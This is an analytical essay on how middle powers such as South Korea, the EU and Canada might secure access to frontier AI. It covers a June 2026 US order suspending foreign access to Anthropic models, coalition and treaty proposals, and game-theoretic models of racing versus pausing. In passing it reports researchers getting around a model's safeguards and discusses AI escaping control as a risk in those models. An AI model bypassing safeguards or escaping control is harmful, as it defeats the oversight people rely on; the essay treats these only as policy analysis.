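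Together, the arguments favor spending hundreds of millions of dollars on competent models and enough chips to run them. The case for spending billions to catch the leaders is much weaker, unless a country is willing to keep raising the sum every year. South Korea may be willing, since its science ministry's AI budget rose by 84% for 2027.

### Three possible futures

If takeoff comes in 2027–2028, the models these programs build are unlikely to affect it. The gigafactories won't be open, Noetra's first large model is due around fiscal 2028, and South Korea's frontier program may start work in February 2027, a month before the takeoff begins in *AI 2027*. The programs also wouldn't make the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because everyone would know how far behind the programs were.

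These countries' chips could matter more than their models. If South Korea's whole order had arrived and a leading laboratory could rent it, the laboratory would gain about 650,000 H100-equivalents, between a fifth and a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That gain would matter less by 2027, because the leading laboratories are also adding compute. Most of these chips will belong to companies with their own plans for them, and Washington would presumably stop any transfer to China. Researchers with frontier experience may be more valuable than the chips, because they could tell their governments what an American laboratory's claims meant while there was still time to react.

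A later date for AGI would improve South Korea's prospects most. Between January and August 2026, the best American score rose by 12 points and the best Korean one by 15. At those rates, South Korea would catch up around autumn 2029. This estimate rests on only two data points, and an index that measures known tasks may not capture what decides a race. But it shows how South Korea could be a real contender by the early 2030s if its budgets keep growing. By then the gigafactories could also be running at full size, and Japan could be making some advanced chips of its own if Rapidus succeeds.

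A Korean developer, or a joint project with European and Japanese partners, could make the race more dangerous if it caught up with the top two. Extra teams usually have this effect in the same model. The new contender might also publish its weights, as the Korean teams do now. That would make it harder for either superpower to keep advanced AI to itself, but it would also help the runner-up.

All four programs look better if AI progress plateaus. If American models had stopped improving in August 2026 and Korean ones had kept gaining at the same rate, the Korean models would have caught up by spring 2027. Other countries would catch up more slowly, and a gigafactory that opened in 2029 would still be in time to matter. Governments could then run models nearly as good as anyone's on chips they already owned. No one would reach AGI, but governments' choices would still affect prices, jobs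 and how much they depended on foreign companies.

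## Dependence on American frontier models

Countries whose own models trail the frontier can use the best American ones, but only as long as the developer and the US government allow it. Access dependence means that a country's ministries, companies and researchers rely on a model that a foreign supplier runs on servers it controls. They can lose access in a day, because they never had the weights. A cutoff of foreign chips takes effect more slowly, because the country keeps the chips it already has.

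A country can depend on American chips without depending on American models, or the reverse. South Korean teams train their own models on Nvidia chips, while a small state with no data centers could come to rely on Anthropic's Claude for much of its administration. A country that hosts the servers still depends on an American developer for access if that developer controls the weights stored on them.

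Withdrawing a model is also easy to undo. A developer can restore a service overnight, whereas making up for a year of missed chip deliveries can take years. An American official who is unsure whether a cut-off is wise therefore has less reason to hesitate than with a chip embargo.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. A Financial Times list, cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, names 14 of the countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but no Gulf state. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic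 to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to join.

The following week Anthropic released two newer models, Mythos 5 and a more restricted public version called Fable 5. On 12 June it received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

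The letter gave no details of the security concern. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

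The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

It is less clear that the allied institutions in Project Glasswing lost anything. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents the order as reversing the access that allies had gained less than two weeks before. But those institutions had been offered Mythos Preview, the order named Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. Under that wording, an electricity company in Belgium with access to Mythos Preview could have kept using it to scan its software throughout. Some of the new partners probably had no access yet, because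 Anthropic required each to meet its security standards first.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6, whose flagship version is Sol, but on 26 June it announced only a limited preview, with general release to follow "in the coming weeks" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had limited the release at the government's request, had told officials who the first partners were, and didn't want the arrangement to become the "long-term default". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved customers one at a time, and calls this the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed access list. An executive order of 2 June had provided only for voluntary review before release.

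In late June, the US government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for some users, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences. The letter came 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, and the government later dropped its limits on GPT-5.6 as well.

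The settlement left foreign customers with less than they had before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how Fable 5 came back with new safeguards and a fallback to an older model. Noqta (2026), a less established source, reports that Lutnick's letter allowed the government to reimpose the controls if "circumstances change". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

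### How allied governments responded

Allied governments seem to have said little in public during the 18 days, and there is no sign that any of them threatened to withhold anything in return. Companies and commentators were more vocal. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, wrote for Canadian readers that the order had shocked the technology industry. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity and urged them to work together, as they had in earlier cyber crises.

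Allies may have kept quiet because American customers had also lost the models, which made the order look less like discrimination. At least one ally also knew something about what the models could do, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, allied governments are "out of the loop". Eighteen days is also a short time for one cabinet to agree on a position, let alone 27 European governments.

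The longer-term response has been to look for alternatives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe governments as scrambling, with some building sovereign models, some promoting adoption, and many yet to make a serious move. South Korea's new frontier program is the most expensive of these efforts, though the vice minister who defended it cited Mythos's abilities, not the American order.

### Carnegie's four worlds

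Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and how large the frontier premium is, meaning the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or otherwise cheap ones. Combining these variables gives four worlds. The response in the first row of the table is Carnegie's advice, and the other three are inferences from the variables.

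| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Best response for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs, and trade it for access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Put cheap models to work quickly, starting with cyber defense |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Qualify for the top tier and get guarantees in writing |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Spread AI through the economy and buy from whoever is cheapest |

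In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, American export controls keep China short of chips, and developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The American lead over China grows, and security agencies push to restrict models with military uses. A country keeps its access to American frontier models only if cutting it off would hurt the United States.

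In Transform or Die, the problem is the opposite, because dangerous abilities spread to everyone. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. Washington couldn't protect its allies from such models by restricting its own. A government would need enough chips to run good open models, and would have to fix the flaws in its hospitals' and power companies' software before attackers found them.

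Under tiered access, the supplier's government sorts customers into groups and gives each group different models, or the same model at different times. The Biden administration's diffusion framework applied this approach to chips, and the customer list for GPT-5.6 applied it to a model. In Carnegie's scenario of the same name, progress is slow enough for a country to negotiate its way into a higher tier, and a year in a lower one is a nuisance but not a disaster. A sovereign frontier model also makes the most sense in this scenario, because the advantage of having one is worth pursuing and the leaders aren't pulling ahead too quickly.

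If both progress and the premium are modest, AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies. Dependence on American models then hardly matters, because a customer who loses one supplier can switch to another that is almost as good. The competent national models that South Korea already has would be enough.

The two-player scenarios assume Chokepoint World. In *AI 2027* progress is very fast, the best models stay inside OpenBrain, and foreign governments have no adequate substitute. The Five Eyes' limited access in August is tiered access within that world. Carnegie acknowledges that the two variables aren't independent. When algorithmic progress runs at fifty times its usual speed, as it does in *AI 2027*, an open model one month behind is missing about four years of ordinary progress. Fast progress therefore tends to create a large premium by itself, unless somebody steals, copies or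 gives away the new models almost at once.

### Which strategies hold up in several worlds?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend supply-chain leverage as the most robust strategy because they think it helps in almost every future, and helps most where AI most threatens a middle power's position. Their example is Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. The example also shows that a chokepoint takes many years to build. In Chokepoint World, where the strategy is worth most, a country that doesn't already have a chokepoint has no time to acquire one. Even the Netherlands, which has one, would need more than a year to reduce anyone's supply of chips.

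Forethought suggests quicker ways to secure access, such as building data centers for American developers in return for a guarantee, buying shares in the developers once they are listed, and using their models so widely that a cut-off would be costly for the developers. The events of June cast doubt on all three. Anthropic said the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, so wide use had not protected them. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the month before. Hosting would not have helped either, because the order was based on the user's nationality, regardless of where the servers were. An Emirati customer would have lost access even to a model running in Abu Dhabi.

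Domestic computing capacity keeps its value better because a country can run open models on it when the premium is small and offer it to an American developer when the premium is large. Officials who can test models and judge a laboratory's claims are useful in all four scenarios and cost far less than a training run.

In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) objects to Europe offering American cloud companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in the hope of access to frontier models. She predicts that closer integration with American laboratories will only deepen Europe's capture. She also doubts that frontier models are the core of all economic value. If she is right about that, the bargain is bad because Europe would be paying for economic value it could get elsewhere.

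Leicht disagrees in *Import Imperatives*. He admits that nobody knows how many tasks will need the very best AI, but thinks the chance that many will is high enough that a responsible middle power shouldn't give up access. Many governments are unconvinced because, as Leicht explains in *The Delhi Gap*, the Americans who predict superintelligence are also trying to sell it. That is a fair reason for suspicion but a poor guide to how much more the best models are worth, since they could be better even if their sellers exaggerate.

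### Would the United States cut off its allies?

The main reason to expect the United States to restrict foreign access to its frontier models is security. Leicht points out that a government which believes advanced AI will decide wars has good reason to guard it closely, even from third countries. Officials now also have a tested way to do so. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, American export controls had for years covered chips and tools but not access to AI itself. In June, a single letter extended them to a commercial service within hours.

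A second cut-off would do less harm to the United States than the first. The first also cut off American customers, which must have added to the pressure to end it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. Once developers have these controls, they will be able to comply with an order against foreigners without cutting off Americans.

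The June order, though, is weak evidence of American intentions towards allies. The government was already quarrelling with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Export controls apply to transfers to foreigners, including those on American soil, so an official who uses them to stop a model quickly has to define the ban by nationality. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, listed "international partners and allies" among those whose security the administration was prioritizing. The order does suggest that allies can lose access because of a dispute that doesn't involve them.

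Lost revenue is the most obvious reason for restraint. American developers need foreign customers, and Washington wants other countries to build on American technology. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that the United States has only a limited and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI sovereignty has become more popular among middle powers that want to depend less on Washington and Beijing, though it questions whether they can achieve it. A cut-off would presumably make more of them try. These concerns didn't prevent the order. Davies dismissed them at the time, writing that some things mattered more than revenue and a company's valuation before its listing.

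Because open models offer an alternative, the United States can cut countries off from its own models for only so long before it helps China. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* notes that the ban ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. Countries that can deal with both sides are already doing so. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in June and became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation three weeks later. The US State Department has since warned that partners can't take a substantial part in both, but the warning will deter them only while American models are clearly better.

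Allied leverage played no visible part in the reversal. Lutnick said that his department had spent the intervening weeks working with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5, and his account mentioned no foreign government. The cut-off lasted 18 days, so Dutch or Korean suppliers could hardly have done anything about it, though they might still deter one that lasted for years.

The quick reversal is reassuring at today's pace of progress, when most users lose very little by going 18 days without the newest model. At the pace *AI 2027* depicts for September 2027, 18 days would bring about as much algorithmic progress as two and a half ordinary years.

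A lasting ban on all allies therefore seems unlikely while progress is moderate and decent alternatives exist. Delays and ranked access are much more likely, and the US government has already tried both. In a fast takeoff, the government wouldn't have to withdraw any access that allies already have. A developer that never releases its best model loses no existing customers and breaks no contracts, and foreign governments may not know what to ask for. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 is a closer precedent for this than the order against Anthropic. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain goes further and keeps Agent-3 to itself.

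Depending on American models also weakens a country's other leverage. If the Netherlands halted ASML's deliveries, Washington could cut off Dutch access to American models the same day, and that threat will grow stronger as the models improve.

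## Coalitions to build, to bargain or to slow the race

Washington could punish the Netherlands within a day for an embargo that would take more than a year to work. Punishing ten countries at once would be harder, so most plans for middle powers involve a coalition. Some writers want the coalition to build a frontier model, others want it to bargain for access to American models, and others want it to slow or stop the race.

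### A jointly funded frontier developer

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) asks what it would take for middle powers to own a frontier developer. He wrote the essay within days of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. He assumes that the best AI gives its owner a decisive economic and military lead, and that no ally can rely on the United States to share it. If both premises are true, a country that wants certainty needs its own frontier system, and Leicht dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre". He isn't sure that either premise is true. He expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd.

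In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast about AI, Leicht estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. Governments would have to pay, because private capital markets outside the United States are too shallow. They would pay the full amount on the first day so that no member could leave and take its share. A private company organized like an American AI laboratory would spend the money, mostly on chips and on engineers hired away from other laboratories. Each government would name one person to deal with the company's board and otherwise leave it alone. Leicht compares the project to a warplane, which governments buy without expecting a profit.

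The table sets these figures beside those of current companies. The H100-equivalents and gigawatts assume that the chips are GB300s.

| | Proposed project | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $125 billion a year on average | Amazon's capital spending in 2026: $220 billion |
| Chips | 3 million, or about 7.5 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI at the end of 2025: 2–3 million H100-equivalents |
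| Power | About 5.8 GW | OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027: at least 10 GW |
| Time | Four years | Takeoff in *AI 2027*: March to December 2027 |

The budget is plausible for that number of chips. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the data centers would cost about $290 billion, which leaves $210 billion for salaries, electricity and other costs. The average of $125 billion a year is more than the nearly $100 billion that the Oxford Martin School expected China to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Brookings puts the 2026 capital spending of five American companies above $700 billion and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach that. But a coalition would have to keep up with only one frontier developer, and the five companies also use their data centers to serve ordinary customers.

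The schedule is a bigger problem than the money. By 2030 the project would have about half the capacity that OpenAI expects to have in 2027, so the model it built might no longer be at the frontier. Leicht partly allows for this by adding $100 billion to the price for every six months of delay. He fears that by the time governments had agreed to $600 billion, the project would need $1 trillion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, not counting the search for land and early planning. A coalition that approved its sites in January 2027 would be unlikely to have a large one running in Europe before 2029.

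Leicht's ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, plus Taiwan if it were willing to take the risk. He thinks only the EU, Canada and Australia are likely to start the coalition. Britain, Japan and South Korea still have reasonably good relations with Washington and more to lose by joining, and Washington could offer a wavering member new data centers and an exemption from export controls. Without Japan and South Korea, though, the coalition would have neither high-bandwidth memory nor most of its potential leverage over chipmaking.

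It would need that leverage because the project seeks independence from the United States but depends on it for chips and coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of the programming at frontier laboratories. The United States could refuse to license the chips or cut off access to the agents. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to Paris and lost that access would work much more slowly, and the gap would widen as American agents improved. Leicht suggests buying access to American agents early and replacing them with the project's own as soon as possible. To secure the chips, he would use the supply of Dutch, Japanese and South Korean equipment and memory as leverage. He also hopes that officials in Washington won't take the project seriously until the chips are running.

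That last hope seems optimistic, because parliaments would have to approve $500 billion in public. Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen.

His interviewer, Tom Reed, asks why the coalition shouldn't build an open model that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht answers that an independent follower would cost almost as much as a leader, while a follower that copied American models would fail once the companies stopped selling them. He also thinks the American government would hate the idea, because every dangerous ability would reach terrorists a few months after American laboratories developed it. South Korea's results suggest that he overstates the cost, because its companies were a little over seven months behind in August 2026 while spending a tiny fraction of $500 billion. He is probably right that a follower would be little use in a takeoff, when seven months could bring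 decades' worth of ordinary progress.

*Capability club*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes a cheaper plan in which the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea would form a club. Because the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024 and everyone else released 13, the club would look for a different route to the frontier, perhaps through AI for robots. Members would open their public computing centers to each other and share the results with poorer countries. As a model for other members, the paper cites the Frontier AI Initiative, which France and Germany announced in November 2025 with the backing of 30 leading researchers.

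ECFR gives no cost or date for a joint frontier model. It cites leading experts who think current methods may soon run into limits, though American models' benchmark scores kept rising quickly in 2026. Even if the experts are wrong, ECFR argues, work on other methods could lead to better algorithms and make frontier development cheaper. But it accepts that any new method would still need a lot of computing power. The club may well be a good research program, but it seems unlikely to change who reaches AGI first unless the American approach stalls.

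### Data centers in return for access

*The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, proposes that democracies host more of America's data centers instead of competing with them. It argues that the main advantage a host can offer is getting data centers running sooner. In the paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices costs it $441 million. American projects face long waits for grid connections and growing local opposition, so an ally that could connect a site sooner would be valuable to an American company. In return, the ally would get tax revenue and a say in how companies use AI.

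At present, however, the UAE is the only one of the other nine countries in the model that builds faster than the United States, at 22 months, and it isn't a democracy. If American projects took a year longer, Finland, Canada and India would also become better places to invest. In a long war with Iran, the UAE would fall to sixth place. So the allies' bargaining position depends on setbacks in other countries or on reforms that shorten their own queues.

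Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of hosts to OPEC and think even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real damage if the hosts could credibly switch it off. By the same arithmetic as for Stargate UAE, losing 5% of the world's compute with six months of research left would delay American companies as a group by about two weeks. If all of that 5% belonged to one leading developer with 17.5% of the world's compute, it would lose more than two months, but no developer is likely to put so much of its compute in countries that might act together against it.

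Leicht prefers this kind of bargain to his moonshot. In his version, a country would build about a gigawatt of data-center capacity within one to two years, and the developer would promise in writing to release its models there at the same time as in the United States. When he gave the interview, he knew of no data-center deal that included such a promise. He would rather the country make the deal with a company than with Washington. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble in December 2025, when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI later backed out of its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A company with several gigawatts abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions on the countries hosting them.

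Reed objects that the labs would be powerless if the US government intervened, as it had that June. Leicht considers the June order irrelevant because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone, Americans included, and so would not have broken a promise of equal treatment. That defense will fail once developers can check their users' nationality, because they could then cut off only foreigners, and a contract with a host country wouldn't excuse them from obeying an order to do so.

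In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds Agent-3 even from American customers, so equal treatment with them would also have been worthless. Leicht accepts that his bargain covers only the commercial market. Access to restricted models would depend mainly on whether a country's companies and agencies met American security standards, including limits on their ties to China.

Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that middle powers pool their chokepoints and bargain for access before spending anything on a model of their own. The coalition could combine Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. It might break up when Washington offered its members separate deals. The moonshot might break up too, but that would waste $500 billion. If the coalition held together, it could build a model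 later.

This order is better if money is the main risk. But it fits badly with Leicht's plan, which needs Washington to underestimate his project at first. Washington would no longer underestimate a coalition that had just threatened America's chip supply. The comparison also leaves out retaliation. A bargaining coalition doesn't need $500 billion, but it could still lose cloud services, trade and intelligence cooperation.

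In the second stage of Forethought's strategy, middle powers would also use their bargaining power to make sure that a superintelligent AI, once developed, refuses to crush them. This would be worth far more to them than early access to a product, but a government would need some way to check what the developer had trained the AI to do. It would also have to ask before the takeoff made its contribution unnecessary.

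### Pax Silica

The main existing coalition is Pax Silica, led by Washington, whose members include Japan, South Korea, the EU and Kazakhstan. According to a description of its terms quoted in Asia Times, members commit to a process for aligning their export controls, screening foreign investment, responding to dumping and securing supply chain chokepoints. The American fact sheet describes the coalition as a response to partners' demand for closer cooperation, while a critical commentary in Asia Times interprets it as a demand that partners stop cooperating with China.

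A commitment to a process is weaker than a commitment to a result, and the events of 2026 suggest that the process hasn't gone very far. Allied export controls don't seem to be aligned yet, since Congress saw reason to write the MATCH Act and the Dutch government rejected it. Members don't seem to have gained secure access to American models either, because the June order made no exception for their citizens. Pax Silica does help the United States limit its partners' dealings with China, as the State Department's warning about the Chinese equivalent showed.

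Pax Silica is close to the opposite of guywj's proposal, even though both would coordinate many of the same suppliers. Under guywj's proposal, the suppliers would use their chokepoints to bargain with the United States, while under Pax Silica the United States organizes those chokepoints against China. A government could try to do both, but it can't easily threaten to withhold a chokepoint it has committed to Pax Silica.

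### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls siding with the United States in this way the Vassal's Wager, a bet that the patron will win, control its AI, avoid a war and still respect its ally. If each of these had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41%. At 60% each, it would be 13%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the ally has little influence over any of them.

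The argument is more convincing as a reason to change the race than as a reason to stay out of an alliance. A rogue AI would kill people in neutral countries too, and a neutral country would have no more protection against a superpower that won. The ally does give up some freedom of action by taking sides, and it may become a target, as the UAE did by hosting American troops, but the argument doesn't show that it has chosen badly.

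Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more favorable to alignment with a superpower, describing it as a deliberate choice that can bring stability and speed. It cites the UAE, which used its capital, energy and location to win a place in America's data-center system and access to advanced models. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The paper was published in February 2026 and updated in March, before the June order showed how quickly Washington could withdraw a model. The UAE got good terms, but the United States can still take back the most important ones.

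The papers also disagree about how likely war is. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects a losing superpower to attack the leader's AI program if it realizes in time that it will lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt this: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Leaders might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. An ally would therefore be in most danger during a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*.

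### A treaty without the superpowers

A companion proposal from the team that named the Vassal's Wager would have middle powers sign a treaty against superintelligence without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Members would stop exporting AI chips and related software to non-members, and stop buying AI services from them. A country that kept doing dangerous AI research outside the treaty's inspection system would face penalties that rose in steps agreed in advance, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves. Members would impose each penalty together so that no single country bore all the retaliation.

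The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would have to follow.

The population condition is hard to meet. The EU, Canada and Australia, Leicht's most likely founders, have about a fifth of the world's GDP but only about 6% of its people. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea brings the population share to roughly 9%. The treaty would need India, which has about 18%, or several other very populous countries. Neither condition requires any member to make chips, so the treaty could take effect without Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, and its members would then have very little to withhold.

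Members would also hurt themselves by refusing American AI services. They would give up the models whose sudden 18-day loss alarmed them in June, this time for much longer. Washington would presumably offer to restore access to any member that left. The team has suggested heavy penalties for members that defect, but these would also make countries more reluctant to join.

The proposal depends on timing, by its own account. If the superpowers believed superintelligence was within reach, economic isolation might not stop them, because they might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. In a fast takeoff, the treaty could work only if its members had signed it beforehand.

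The inspection system could come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the only initial members of its governing council. Other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI may join later, but the council is meant to stay small so that it remains flexible. In a separate article, MIRI argues that a halt can succeed without every country, as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The United States and China don't control all of these by themselves. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have no seat at first, although the agreement would be very hard to enforce without them.

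### Could the United States and China stop by themselves?

A middle-power treaty would be unnecessary if the United States and China had good reasons of their own to stop racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they do. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But if China believed that too, it would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. An AI that could defeat a superpower's military would also be extremely dangerous to the country that built it if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it would give a few people enough power to overthrow American democracy.

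Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* to the state and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

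The result depends on how many states are able to race. With two rivals that decide independently, either of which could ruin the outcome by racing, a state would hold back only if it thought each rival had more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. With five such rivals, the chance would have to be above 64% for each. Katzke and Futerman don't consider this case. They assume that only a few rich states could build superintelligence, and other countries appear mainly as allies that help the United States. The exception is Russia, which they think might join China in wanting to attack American data centers and chip factories. Many of the chip factories that serve American companies are in Taiwan, so a third country would suffer some of the damage.

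*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the same choice with more variables. Each of two states either pauses, which is safe, or races, which is faster but brings a 15% risk of disaster if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both sides lose *C* if the AI escapes control, and *C* can be greater than 1 because extinction may be much worse than victory is good. The model also includes the leader's advantage in capability, *Δ*, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, *σ*.

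The table gives the results of their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1). At *Δ* = 0.2 the leader wins 88% of the time if both sides make the same choice.

| What the two states do | *C* if they are equal (*Δ* = 0) | *C* if one leads (*Δ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
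| Both pause if they trust each other, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by the concentration of compute and talent, and expect extra players to make a pause less likely. But a country outside the game could still affect whether the two players pause. If it sold chips to the laggard and closed the gap, a joint pause would become possible when losing control was 1.6 times as bad as winning was good, instead of 3.6 times, though the pause would then depend on trust. Reducing the winner's advantage also makes a pause easier. At *W* = 0.7, equal rivals could agree to pause once the cost of losing control reached about 0.8. Middle powers that kept real economic and military strength would presumably leave the winner with less to gain.

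Middle powers could also change how dangerous the two leaders think superintelligence is. To show that this perceived danger is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite polls, statements by scientists and government action since 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes. Middle powers hosted both summits. The US evidence is less encouraging because it includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven contributors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The formulas don't depend on these ties, but readers may want to treat the paper's optimism about public opinion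 with some caution.

### What governments have done so far

The best-known call for a coalition in 2026 came from Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. In a speech at Davos in January, he urged middle powers to work together so that hegemonic powers couldn't coerce them. The speech wasn't mainly about AI, but ECFR and others soon applied its argument to AI.

In February, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first global AI summit held in the global south, which focused on sharing AI's benefits across all regions. ECFR hoped the EU would use the meeting to look for partners for its club, and advised it to leave regulation for later because most middle powers weren't interested in it. Japan's AI law favors innovation, and India has chosen a light approach to governance. This hurts the prospects of a treaty against superintelligence, which could hardly reach its population threshold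 without India.

When the June order came four months later, allied governments seem to have made no joint response. Their clearest moves since September have also been mostly national. South Korea's parliament funded its own frontier program, and the Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act. The European Commission supported the Dutch, which makes this the closest thing to collective resistance so far, but the dispute is about sales to China, not about slowing AI down.

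### Could the summits in *AI 2027* have worked?

The October summits in *AI 2027* bring together Europe, India, Israel, Russia and China. If Europe means the EU, the participants have roughly two-fifths of the world's population and GDP, twice what the middle-power treaty requires. The group has much less leverage over supply chains, because the scenario doesn't mention Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, and withholding Dutch lithography machines would take effect too slowly to work as a threat.

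By the time the newspapers report what OpenBrain has built, no outside government, not even Taiwan's, can stop it by withholding chips or power. On the assumptions used earlier for chip deliveries, a halt in deliveries from Taiwan that began in October would leave the world with 13% less compute in December and delay the laboratories by about five days. Switching off all the American-owned data centers in third countries, which by a rough estimate hold 7–10% of the world's compute, would delay American companies by six to nine days.

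The summits could still have influenced the vote, because two people could have changed the result. Some committee members already fear their own AI, and their main reason to continue is that China might overtake them. China is calling for a pause, but these members would suspect a trick because China is behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard may well keep racing while the leader pauses. The committee has no way to check whether China has paused.

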